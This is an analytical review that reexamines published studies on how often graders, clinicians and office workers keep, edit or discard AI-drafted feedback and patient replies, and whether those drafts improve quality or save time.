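The drafts didn't save time. Assistants spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer on the feedback step when a draft was available (p = 0.012). The third assignment raised this average. The difference there was 24.5 seconds, but that estimate is extremely uncertain, probably because of a few long pauses. On each of the other three assignments, the difference was between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds, which is enough time to read 20 to 30 words. Mahinpei and colleagues reproduce an example draft for a correct answer that is about 40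 words long, so assistants probably skimmed or skipped many of the drafts.

Assistants sometimes learned something from reading the drafts. For 3.9% of the answers, they reported that they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. One compared the drafts to "an attention check" that caught minor points in a long answer.

Students gave the comments they received nearly the same average rating with drafts available (3.48 out of 5) as without (3.47). The ratings cover only comments that students received and chose to rate, so they don't measure how much students benefit from getting a comment when they would otherwise have received none.

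Three experts who knew the course but had not taken part in the experiment then compared comments in pairs. The two comments in each pair were on answers to the same question that had received the same score, and the experts didn't know which comment came from the group with drafts. Across 105 pairs, they preferred the draft group's comment in 61.9%, the other comment in 3.8%, and neither in the rest. Most preferences were mild. When the experts favored the draft group's comment, they gave specificity as a reason in 91% of cases and correctness in only 12%.

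This is good evidence that offering drafts did not make the comments worse, as judged by the experts. It is weaker evidence about the drafts themselves, because assistants in the draft group wrote nearly half their comments without using a draft.

### Did the assistants adapt the drafts or copy them?

Mahinpei and colleagues base their claim that assistants "adapt rather than copy" the drafts on an average ROUGE-L of 0.60, which combines comments that used the draft with comments that did not. A separate average for each kind of comment can be estimated from the published figures for graduates and undergraduates.

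Let u be the average overlap for comments that used the draft and n the average for comments that did not. If u and n are the same in both groups, each group's share of comments that used the draft and its average overlap give one equation:

graduates: 0.82u + 0.18n = 0.76

undergraduates: 0.41u + 0.59n = 0.51

Doubling the undergraduate equation and subtracting the graduate one gives n = 0.26 (0.27 with unrounded percentages), and substituting that back gives u = 0.87. On this estimate, comments that used a draft kept most of its wording, while the other comments overlapped with the draft about as much as two people's comments on the same question might by chance.

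This is an inference that assumes u and n don't vary between the groups. One can test it by using the same two values to predict the overlap in other parts of the data. The predicted overlap is 0.65 for applied questions and 0.54 for conceptual ones, and the real averages are 0.67 and 0.54. For answers with and without mistakes, the predictions are within about 0.01 of the real averages.

The predictions of overlap are less accurate across the assignments. They are close for the first and third (0.63 and 0.53 predicted, 0.61 and 0.53 actual) but too high for the second (0.74 predicted, 0.66 actual). For the last assignment, the prediction is much too low. Assistants said they had used the draft in only 34% of comments, which should give an overlap of about 0.47, but the average was 0.62.

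By then, the assistants may have relied on drafts more than they reported. The number of comments also suggests this. On the last assignment, they reported writing comments without using the draft on 14% of the answers that came with one, but they commented on only 8% of answers in the group without drafts. It is hard to see why they would comment more often if they ignored the drafts, unless the message announcing a draft prompted them to. With only 74 comments, though, a few short ones that happened to resemble their drafts could also have raised the average.

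Graduates who used a draft kept most of it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. Even if their comments that didn't use the draft had an overlap of 0.50 with it, those that did must have averaged 0.82 to bring the overall mean up to 0.76. If the comments that didn't use the draft had no overlap with it, those that did must have averaged 0.93.

The undergraduates' overlap scores are much less conclusive. The average for their comments that used a draft could be anywhere from about 0.52, which would mean heavy rewriting, to 1.00, depending on how much their other comments overlapped by chance. "Adapt rather than copy" may describe the undergraduates fairly. In the interviews, one assistant described starting from a draft and fine-tuning it, and others described similar editing. But seven of the 11 assistants were graduates, and that group's overlap scores suggest light editing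 at most.

An average overlap of 0.87 could come from two-thirds exact copies and one-third reworked comments that score 0.60, or from small edits to every draft, so it doesn't establish how often drafts were kept verbatim. Mahinpei and colleagues have posted their data and analysis scripts in a public repository. Splitting the 432 overlap scores by whether the assistant reported using the draft would make it possible to calculate the average directly instead of inferring it algebraically. Counting the scores of exactly 1 would approximate the verbatim rate.

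### Rates from other grading tools

The largest set of logs comes from 10,195 students at 120 Chinese schools. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 57,954 of these students' essays, half of them first drafts and half revisions. A language model suggested improvements to each first draft, and a teacher could keep, change or remove its suggestions, or add others, before the student saw them. Of the suggestions students received, 58.2% came from the AI.

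That figure can include suggestions that teachers edited quite a lot, because the researchers counted a suggestion as the AI's if its cosine similarity to any of the model's suggestions for the essay was above 0.75. Even a suggestion that a teacher reversed by inserting "not" would almost certainly still count as the AI's.

It probably also understates how often teachers kept what the AI gave them. Wang and colleagues counted the suggestions that teachers added, removed or substantially rewrote. Teachers who started from AI suggestions averaged 0.095 of these changes, and teachers who wrote their own suggestions averaged 3.951. If these are averages per essay, as they appear to be, teachers with AI suggestions made about one substantial change in every ten essays. Most of the 41.8% of suggestions that came from teachers must then belong to essays where teachers wrote their own. And if each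 essay had at least one AI suggestion, teachers who were given AI suggestions kept more than 90% of them in recognizable form.

Wang and colleagues present the drop from 3.951 to 0.095 as a nearly 40-fold cut in workload that leaves the teacher free to act as a gatekeeper. But the number would also fall this far if teachers had more or less stopped reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that teachers might come to rely too heavily on the model over time, but they did not test for this.

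Graders changed far more in a laboratory study. In *CoGrader* (2025), 12 lecturers and experienced teaching assistants each marked five project reports from a master's course on data visualization. On average, they adjusted or overrode 64% of the AI's scores and comments and left about 36% unchanged.

The 64% isn't directly comparable with Tutoria's 78%. It covers only the criteria that graders had marked as needing their own judgement, not those they had handed over to the AI. It also counts a changed score the same as a changed comment. And the participants had 50 minutes to mark five reports, with every click logged, in a study that was partly about whether they would rely on the AI too much. Few people marking at the end of term work under those conditions.

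Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers who tried an AI grading platform in Washington state schools. In the median class, the AI graded 92.2% of the work that students submitted. Either a teacher or a student could start the grading, and the figure measures only how often the AI graded work, not how often teachers kept its comments. Of the 13 teachers who answered a survey, 42% said the AI's feedback was not useful because it was vague or wrong.

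*AICoFe* (Becerra, Palma and Cobos, 2026) describes a system at a university in Madrid that may provide better logs of how teachers edit AI-drafted feedback. Teachers assemble each message from sentences written by three models, and the system stores each model's contribution and how much the teacher changed the text. Teachers can also see this record, so they could notice if they have stopped editing. About 80 students and five teachers now use the system, but Becerra and colleagues have not yet published how often teachers keep the text unchanged.

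### The rates on one denominator

Three of these tools have enough published data for their rates to be compared. The fairest comparison divides by the number of comments graders sent when an AI draft was available, because this excludes answers on which a grader had nothing to say. The last column of the table instead divides by the number of drafts shown.

| Tool | Comments that used the draft | Comments that kept it word for word | Drafts shown that went out unchanged |
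|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoria | 78% or more | 78% | 78% |
| Machine-learning course | 54% | 54% at most | 18% at most |
| FeedbackWriter | 51% | 38% to 51% | 9% to 13% |

The FeedbackWriter figures are ranges because Lu and colleagues report 806 edits to adopted comments without separating AI drafts from stock comments from earlier semesters. The lower figures assume that all 806 edits were to AI drafts, and the higher figures assume that none were.

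Tutoria's teachers kept at least four times as large a share of the drafts they were shown as the graders in either of the other courses. Most of that gap is not evidence of a difference in diligence. FeedbackWriter drafts a comment for every rubric criterion, about 35 per essay, which is more than any sensible grader would send. The Michigan assistants sent fewer than nine comments per essay, counting those from all sources.

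The gap is smaller when measured by comments sent, but it remains. Tutoria's teachers sent the AI's exact words in 78% of cases, compared with at most 51% for the Michigan assistants. The software probably explains some of the difference. Tutoria's teachers supply the verdict and ask for the draft, so the comment is more likely to be usable and they are more likely to want to use it. FeedbackWriter's users do neither, and they can choose a stock comment instead.

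## What AI drafts do to the quality and tailoring of feedback

Researchers measured what students did with the comments for only one of these three tools, FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the Michigan economics course from January to April 2025. For each of two essays, the 354 students submitted a first draft, received comments from their teaching assistant, and handed in a revised final draft for a grade.

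Each of the 11 assistants looked after one section of the course. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which assistants would see AI drafts on the first assignment and swapped the groups for the second, so every assistant worked both with and without the drafts. The assistants marked 1,366 essays, 703 of them with AI drafts.

For the rest, they used a version of the software without AI and had the same rubric and stock comments in a spreadsheet they had to open separately. The AI version showed a box for every rubric item next to the essay, and one assistant said seeing them all made it harder to miss one. The trial therefore tests AI drafts together with a convenient checklist, and the checklist may account for some of the benefit.

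### How much of the AI's wording the assistants kept

When they had AI drafts, the assistants left 6,121 comments. They inserted an AI draft 3,141 times (51.3%) and a stock comment 1,348 times (22%), and wrote the remaining comments, about 1,630 (27%), themselves.

They inserted 4,489 suggestions of both kinds and then edited 806 of them, leaving about 82% unchanged. For AI drafts alone, the share left unchanged is between 74% (2,335 of 3,141), if all 806 edits were to AI drafts, and 100%, if none were.

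The adoption rate, 51.3% overall, also varied widely between stages of the course. The published averages per essay imply that on the first assignment, 34% of comments on first drafts and 79% of comments on final drafts came from the AI. On the second assignment, the shares were 51% for first drafts and 48% for final drafts. Only comments on first drafts could help students revise, and 43% of those came from the AI. On the second assignment, almost half of the AI comments that assistants used on first drafts were praise.

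### Longer and more specific comments

Students received much more feedback when their assistant had AI drafts. The comments also scored higher on four measures of quality.

| | With AI drafts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Share of rubric items covered | 19.5% | 16.5% |
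| Actionable | 89% | 76% |
| Leaves the student to work out the answer | 93% | 82% |
| Supportive in tone | 97% | 81% |
| Accurate | 98% | 96% |

With about 35 rubric items per essay, the extra coverage amounts to one more item. Students got 82% more words, so most of the additional text expanded on roughly the same number of points. Some of it summarized what the student had already done, which assistants rarely did without AI.

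"Actionable" is the closest of these measures to tailoring, because a comment had to be specific and personalized to count. For example, two students in the study had each failed to develop their solution to a market failure. One had proposed a tax without discussing how large it should be, and the comment written with AI asked, "How can the efficient size of a tax be determined". An assistant working without AI told the other student to "expand well on a thoughtful, well-reasoned solution", which repeats the rubric and would suit any essay that fell short on that item.

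Lu and colleagues examined 50 such pairs and concluded that comments written with AI were more closely tailored. But they excluded unedited stock comments from the AI condition and don't mention doing the same for the other condition. Stock comments are generic, and they made up over a fifth of what assistants sent in the AI condition, so excluding them from only that condition would make its comments look more tailored than they were.

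GPT-4.1 produced the ratings in the table. Two researchers labelled 100 comments without knowing which condition they came from, and the model's ratings agreed closely with theirs. But the measures favor the AI drafts by design, because GPT-4o was prompted to ask questions without revealing the answer, and the second quality measure gives higher ratings to comments that do this. One assistant working without AI wrote that water demand would not fall, "but there would be a decrease in quantity demanded". That comment is correct and easy to follow, but it gives away the answer.

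### Where the drafts were too generic

The rule against giving answers away also made some AI drafts less useful. It caused the most trouble with near misses like the one in the oat-milk essay. Assistants fixed those drafts by adding a cue. One told a student, "you mention deadweight loss, but fail to really explain what it means." Another hinted that the proposed solution "changes the type of good". Others quoted the essay or named the section that needed work.

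Assistants also combined comments. When a student confused demand with quantity demanded, or left out the analysis of who gains and loses from a policy, FeedbackWriter drafted a separate comment for each rubric item the mistake affected. Some assistants replaced these with one comment about the underlying misunderstanding. FeedbackWriter could not do this because it drafts each comment from a single rubric item.

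Many of the other edits made comments shorter. Several assistants deleted the AI's acknowledgement of what the student had got right, which Lu and colleagues count among the strengths of its comments. One assistant said that students are busy and skip long comments. Nobody tested whether students did better with or without the acknowledgements.

One assistant preferred the generic comments for problems that ran through a whole essay, such as misused terms, because a comment that doesn't point to a particular sentence makes the student look for every instance.

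### Better revisions but no better test scores

Students improved their essays more when their assistant had AI drafts. Scores rose from 47% to 69% with the drafts and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for differences between students, assistants and assignments, Lu and colleagues estimate that the drafts raised final scores by five percentage points (p < 0.001), or about two rubric items.

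Before adjustment, the final scores differ by only two points. Based on the published coefficients, the adjustment accounts for roughly the other three. It adds about 1.7 points because students in the AI condition started with weaker first drafts, and about 1.2 because more of their essays came from the first assignment, on which final scores were lower. Both adjustments are reasonable.

Lu and colleagues also express the gain as an effect size, Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. They report d = 0.50 and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. A five-point gain gives a d of 0.50 only if the standard deviation is about 10 points, but the standard deviation of the final scores was 17. Dividing by 17 gives a d of about 0.3, enough to move a student to about the 62nd percentile. Lu and colleagues may have divided by the standard deviation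 left over after their adjustments, in which case the 70th percentile isn't a rank among students' final scores, as most readers would assume.

The result is probably also less certain than the p-value suggests. The statistical model accounts for some assistants having students who do better, but not for the AI helping some assistants more than others. With only 11 assistants, a few who benefited a lot could account for much of the result.

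The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it, but they wrote far more when they used it. One of them nevertheless said that feedback was "much quicker with the AI".

After each assignment, students could take a quiz for extra credit. People who did not know which feedback a student had received marked the quizzes by hand, so the scores are the only outcome in the trial that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. The average was 59% in the AI condition and 56% in the other, but a larger share of the scores in the AI condition came from the first quiz, on which students did about 35 points better. That imbalance explains the lead, since it alone would produce a gap of about 3.4 points. After Lu and colleagues adjusted for the assignment and other factors, the difference was −0.7 points (p = 0.31).

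Their adjustment also holds the quality of the final essay constant. This is a flaw, because if AI drafts help students write better essays and writing better essays helps them learn, the adjustment removes that benefit. It makes little difference here, since the study estimates that a five-point gain on the essay goes with a gain of less than half a point on the quiz, so the total effect would still be close to zero.

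A smaller share of students took the quiz after getting feedback written with AI (71% against 78% on the first assignment, and 84% against 91% on the second). Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in participation, but if weaker students were the ones who skipped the quiz, the results would make the AI feedback look slightly better than it was.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each concept to raise their test scores. That is plausible, and the trial may also have been too small to detect a slight effect on learning. There is evidence that AI drafts helped students improve an essay, but none that they helped students learn more economics.

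### Did adopting more drafts help?

Students improved more when their assistants had used more of the AI's critical comments. Each one they used was associated with a final score about half a point higher (p = 0.027). The AI's praise made no measurable difference.

Lu and colleagues randomized access to the drafts, but the assistants decided how many to use. Assistants may have inserted more comments for students who seemed likely to act on them, or thorough assistants may have used more drafts and also given better help in other ways. More comments of any kind might also help. Each extra comment that assistants wrote outside the rubric boxes was associated with a gain of 0.2 points, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 is well within the margin of error. The analysis therefore can't show that an AI comment helped more than one the assistant wrote.

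Taken literally, the same analysis also predicts that a student in the AI condition would score four points higher than one in the other condition even if the assistant had inserted no suggestions. If so, most of the five-point benefit came from something other than the drafted wording. The AI's labels and highlighted sentences may have helped assistants notice gaps that they then wrote about in their own words. Several assistants working without AI reported finding mistakes in the final draft that they had missed in the first. Biased scoring of the essays could also produce the same pattern.

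### An AI scored the revisions

GPT-4o scored both drafts of every essay, using the same instructions for judging rubric items that it had used to prepare feedback. This could favor students who had received its comments. Suppose GPT-4o interprets "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" as one that mentions cost. Students would get comments about cost and add a sentence, and GPT-4o would mark the item as met. An assistant working without AI might request something that an economist would value more, but the student would get no credit for it.

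Lu and colleagues say they used an AI scorer because the assistants' grades on first drafts were provisional and their standards differed even after repeated meetings to align them. Marking every essay would also have taken one person far too long. On the risk of bias, they argue that models mainly favor text they wrote themselves, whereas students wrote these essays. The AI's comments did not contain the answers, so they could influence the essays only indirectly.

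This is a good answer to the worry that GPT-4o might reward its own style. It doesn't address the worry raised by the example above, where the student's sentence contains none of the AI's wording but satisfies the AI's peculiar reading of the rubric.

The check against a human expert helps only partly. GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on 15.4% of judgements, or about five of the 35 rubric items in each essay. If those errors were equally common in both conditions, they could not have created the benefit and may have hidden some of it. But the whole benefit is about two items per essay, so none of it would be real if GPT-4o wrongly gave credit for two more items per essay in the AI condition than in the other. Lu and colleagues don't report the errors separately for each condition.

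The researchers found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert about as often as GPT-4o did. Rescoring all the essays with one of those models would be a cheap test, although different models may misread a rubric in the same way. A better test would be to have experts mark a few hundred final drafts without knowing which feedback the students had received.

### Do AI scorers reward AI wording?

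Tests of a German writing tool suggest that they can. In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) examined FelloFish, which comments on students' drafts and then rates the version they hand in. Its feedback often includes sample sentences, so the researchers took nine short essays on whether to lower the voting age to 14 and revised each in three ways. They copied the suggested sentences as closely as possible, made the same changes in different words, or ignored the feedback and improved the essay as they saw fit.

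On average, FelloFish scored the copied versions 7.6 percentage points above the reworded ones and 13.6 points above the independent revisions. For one essay, the copied version scored 18 points higher than the reworded one. No reworded version scored higher than its copied counterpart, though at least one tied.

FelloFish's scores are also erratic. When Mühlhoff and Quägwer submitted the same essay ten times without changing it, the highest and lowest scores were 12 points apart on average for human-written essays. Each version in the copying test received only one score, so luck could explain any single comparison, but it is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. If copying made no difference, the chance that it would lead to the higher score in all eight comparisons that weren't tied would be 1 in 256.

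The copied versions may simply have been better. In *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026), a reply to critics, Mühlhoff concedes that no independent expert had checked whether the copied and reworded versions were equally good. He now calls the result a serious hint, not proof. He also points to other research in which language models preferred their own output after researchers had controlled for differences in quality. His short English summary, *New Article*, attributes the preference for copied wording to "the systems", but he and Quägwer tested only FelloFish for it.

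They tested a second tool, Edaira, by following its advice through five rounds of revision. Two essays that it had initially rated highly ended up with lower scores. An AI scorer therefore doesn't always give students higher scores for following its advice, which makes a bias in the Michigan trial somewhat less likely.

The Michigan students also had little AI wording to copy, because FeedbackWriter's drafts were mostly questions. A preference for AI wording is a bigger concern for the ratings of the comments, because GPT-4.1 was judging text that another OpenAI model had partly written. GPT-4.1 agreed closely with two human raters, which is some reassurance, but they checked only 100 of the comments.

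### Corrected labels and missed errors

Good feedback depended on someone noticing when the AI had misjudged an essay. Assistants overturned 2,747 of the AI's labels, or 11.3%, and kept 21,523. The expert disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of labels. The gap of about 4 percentage points doesn't measure how many errors the assistants missed, because the labels they overturned may not be the ones the expert disagreed with.

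That would be right only if the assistants had overturned no correct labels, and the published rates don't show whether they did. Suppose both rates applied to the same 1,000 labels, so the expert rejected 154 and the assistants 113. If the expert also rejected all 113 of those, the assistants would have missed 41 errors. If the expert and the assistants rejected entirely different labels, the assistants would have missed all 154 errors and added 113 of their own.

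The two rates also come from different sets of essays. The expert marked a sample of 60, while the assistants' corrections cover the 703 essays in the AI condition. Even the 11.3% is uncertain, because Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 corrections per essay, which comes to about 1,990 in total, or 8% of the labels. They don't explain the difference.

The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes the assistants as having "agreed with 88%" of the AI's judgements. Lu and colleagues likewise cite the labels that assistants kept as evidence that the AI scorer is valid. But keeping a label required no action, so nobody may have checked some of them. Assistants also scored more consistently when they had the AI's labels, possibly because they understood the rubric better or because they were all following the same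 labels.

Assistants made between four and five corrections per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they had worked on with the instructors. The assistants could hardly have grown complacent with practice, because a different group used the AI on the second assignment, but that group may have been less inclined to check the AI's suggestions. The expert marked 30 essays from each assignment. If the AI agreed with the expert much more often on the second, the assistants were right to correct less, but Lu and colleagues published only the agreement figure for both assignments combined.

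### Does editing improve a draft?

The trial compared assistants who had AI drafts with assistants who did not. No students received the AI's comments unedited, so the trial can't show whether the assistants improved on them. Lu and colleagues expect that they did, and point to the overturned labels, the stock comments and the 806 edits. The assistants did change the AI's feedback in many places, and some of the near-miss edits look like clear improvements. But they may also have removed feedback that would have helped.

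Few studies compare feedback from people, from AI, and from the two together. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, Pahi and colleagues (2024) found that teaching assistants and AI produced better feedback together than either did alone. Lu and colleagues describe the advantages over AI feedback as technical quality and a better sense of what the student should do next. The joint feedback was also better than feedback from people alone at finding gaps and giving encouragement.

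Other comparisons leave out one of the three. In a study by Qi Lu, Yuan Yao and colleagues (2024), students who didn't know who had written the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's but less than 20% of their instructors'. In the course with optional comments, experts who didn't know which group a comment came from tended to prefer the group with AI drafts, but nobody rated the drafts on their own. In *Human-in-the-Loop, Not Hands-Off*, Krsteska, Zhang and Crovella compared 12 lightly edited AI comments with 21 ordinary ones and found no significant differences. They also report an average of 3.25 on a scale with a maximum of 3, which is impossible.

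HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models answer health questions, offers a more direct comparison from medicine. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers, some from scratch and others building on answers from its models. Physicians improved on the answers from its September 2024 models, but not on those from its April 2025 models. Physicians who worked from scratch scored lowest. A model graded all the answers against criteria that physicians had written, so the doubts about AI scorers apply here too. Doctors also don't normally write replies for a chatbot.

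The Michigan data give one reason to doubt that graders, too, will add less to AI drafts as models improve. GPT-5's rubric judgements matched the expert's 85.8% of the time, barely more than the 84.6% for the older GPT-4o. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from rubric items that reasonable graders interpret differently, as the assistants did with "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". A more capable model won't necessarily apply the interpretation an instructor has in mind.

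Lu and colleagues could learn more about editing from data they already have. They matched the AI's original comments with the assistants' edited versions, but used the pairs only to describe the kinds of changes the assistants made. Experienced instructors could read each pair alongside the student's essay, without knowing which version had been edited, and choose the one they would rather send.

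## How often other professionals keep AI-drafted text

Clinicians answering patients' messages use AI drafts much less often than most graders do. In the best-known American pilots, run in 2023 and early 2024, clinicians started from the draft 12% to 20% of the time and usually rewrote much of it.

Software that drafts replies to patients works much like grading software. When a patient writes to the clinic through its website, the software passes the message to a language model along with parts of the patient's record. The clinician sees a draft reply next to the message, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, but only seven took place in live systems. All seven used OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Epic's patient-record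 software, so they are in effect several trials of one product, which is now old.

### Use rates in live systems

*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%, the lowest of the well-known rates. The total counts every draft the software generated, which may include drafts for messages that needed no reply.

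At the University of Wisconsin's health system, 27 physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%), as Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*. The rate then rose to 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the pilot and staff had received more training. The paper doesn't give separate rates for physicians and nurses in this last phase, so the physicians may not have changed their habits.

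In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks and found that they used an average of 20% of AI drafts. The study counted only replies for which a draft was available and averaged the clinicians' individual rates, so a doctor who answered three messages had the same weight as a nurse who answered 300. For example, physicians and other senior clinicians in gastroenterology had an average rate of 24%, although as a group they used only about 9% of their drafts. Pooling all the Stanford replies gives a rate of about 14%.

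A later study at NYU Langone Health covered more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When staff saw an AI draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

Two other pilots found much higher rates. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout*, a 2025 report on 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties, gives a mean of 38%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) report that physicians at a university hospital in the Dutch city of Groningen chose the draft for 58% of their replies. But in 302 of the 529 replies that began with a draft, less than a tenth of the wording matched between the draft and what the physician sent. Some physicians may have clicked the wrong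 button and then deleted the draft.

| Pilot | Drafts used | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2,596 | 21,323 drafts generated | 12% |
| Wisconsin, physicians only | 1,327 | 7,605 drafts generated | 17.5% |
| Wisconsin, after nurses joined | 920 | 2,573 drafts generated | 35.8% |
| Stanford | about 1,390 | 9,621 replies with a draft available | 14% |
| Groningen, started from the draft | 529 | 919 replies | 58% |
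| Groningen, kept at least a tenth of the wording | 227 | 919 replies | 25% |

The 25% figure for Groningen may be a little low. The 302 replies counted as having discarded the draft scored 0.58 on a second measure of shared words, compared with 0.16 for replies written from a blank page, so some of the 302 probably borrowed from the draft.

The Stanford and Groningen rates are the fairest to compare with the grading studies because they count replies that people sent. Graders in the Michigan economics course and the machine-learning course used the AI's draft in just over half of the comments they sent. Clinicians at Stanford used AI drafts in about one in seven replies.

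### How much of a used draft survives

In the Wisconsin pilot, Afshar and colleagues also measured editing by counting the character edits between each draft and the final reply, then converting that count to a similarity score between 0 and 1. Only 18 of the 7,605 drafts went out unchanged. Another 184 were "nearly identical", with a similarity of at least 0.975, which allows about a dozen changed characters in a draft of 500. Together these are the 2.6% of drafts that Hu and colleagues' review describes as used with minimal or no editing.

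That percentage is out of all drafts, including the thousands that nobody used. Out of the 1,327 drafts that physicians used, it is about 15%. Another 502 drafts scored between 0.67 and 0.975 for similarity to the physician's reply. If no reply written from scratch scored 0.67 or higher, the remaining 623 "used" drafts, or 47%, were changed so much that they count as different texts on the researchers' scale.

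*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such changes. A patient in San Diego wrote that one knee had improved but an elbow hurt. The draft said that an x-ray or physical therapy might be needed. The physician kept the opening sentence, which expressed pleasure about the knee, but replaced the advice, saying that without a fall or a blow an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. In another reply, the physician kept the AI's good wishes for a trip to Thailand but dropped its offer to prescribe a new dose and asked what the patient thought about the side effects.

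Doctors also edit other kinds of AI draft heavily. Some clinics use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares such drafts with the final notes of 207 clinicians by counting changes in everyday and clinical terms. Most of the clinicians (175) were moderate editors, who left about 5.5% of sections without such a change. Only four accepted essentially everything. A far larger share of Tutoria's teachers never edited a draft, though many of them probably saw only a few.

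### Longer replies, little time saved

Hospitals introduced the drafts mainly to save time. The San Diego pilot is the best test of whether they do, because Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who didn't take part. With access to drafts, physicians' replies were 17.9% longer, and they spent 21.8% more time (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) reading before they began to reply. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Physicians typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70, so they spent nearly six more seconds reading and saved perhaps four on writing.

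The pattern was similar in Groningen. Physicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 74 seconds to write their reply, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page, but they spent longer reading first (53 seconds compared with 34). The total times, 153 and 157 seconds, were not significantly different. Garcia and colleagues also found no significant change in time at Stanford.

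The Stanford clinicians nevertheless reported less exhaustion, and their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. A draft may make a reply easier to start even if the reply takes just as long to finish. However, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. People may also rate a new tool more favorably when their employer asks about it.

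In the NYU study, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds and the others 355, a difference of 7%. But staff chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so for the easier messages. Even if each draft they used did save 24 seconds, they used only 19.4% of the drafts, so the average saving was less than five seconds per message that came with one. If staff spent six seconds glancing at each draft they ignored, they saved nothing overall. The researchers estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

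In the pilot with 323 staff, drafts saved an average of 13 seconds per message. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three, even though clinicians used drafts more often (43%) than scheduling staff did (33%). A high use rate is therefore not a reliable sign that drafts save time.

### How much would a clinician edit a newer draft?

More recent studies have tried to estimate editing without putting the drafts into a live system. The largest, Dartmouth's *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The clinicians had written their replies without AI, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) presents this as a study of a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies. The hospital did not let the researchers try their models on live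 messages. They trained the models on about 144,000 of the conversations and used 700 messages for the tests.

A program estimated the editing by matching each sentence of a clinician's reply with the AI's draft and counting what the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best drafts came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a prompt that described what clinicians tend to include, and would have reduced the work by about 26%.

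That result looks better when compared with a colleague's draft. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Such a draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently write different replies to the same message, and most of those replies are presumably acceptable. A doctor who sees a sensible draft may send it even though she would have written something else.

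The 26% estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic. Snover and colleagues found that comparing machine translations with independently written ones similarly exaggerates how much correction the machine translations need.

Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies do matter, though. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special prompting or training did so in 2% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of their replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft was about adjusting her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that polishing the draft would not have added.

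Timothy Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. If they have to change 75%, he says, they may be better off writing the reply themselves. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

Newer models will probably raise use rates above their 2024 levels. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing, where lower is better, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. However, the clinicians only estimated how much editing they would do, and busy people who expect a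 draft to be good may also check it less.

### Business writing

People kept much more of the AI's text in the best-known experiment on office work, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human-resources staff and managers, and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. The participants wrote pieces such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. They received $10 for taking part and up to $14 more based on ratings from experienced people in their own occupation, who didn't know which participants had used ChatGPT.

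Participants with ChatGPT finished 40% sooner, and their work scored 18% higher. In the ChatGPT group, 68% said they submitted its first output without editing it.

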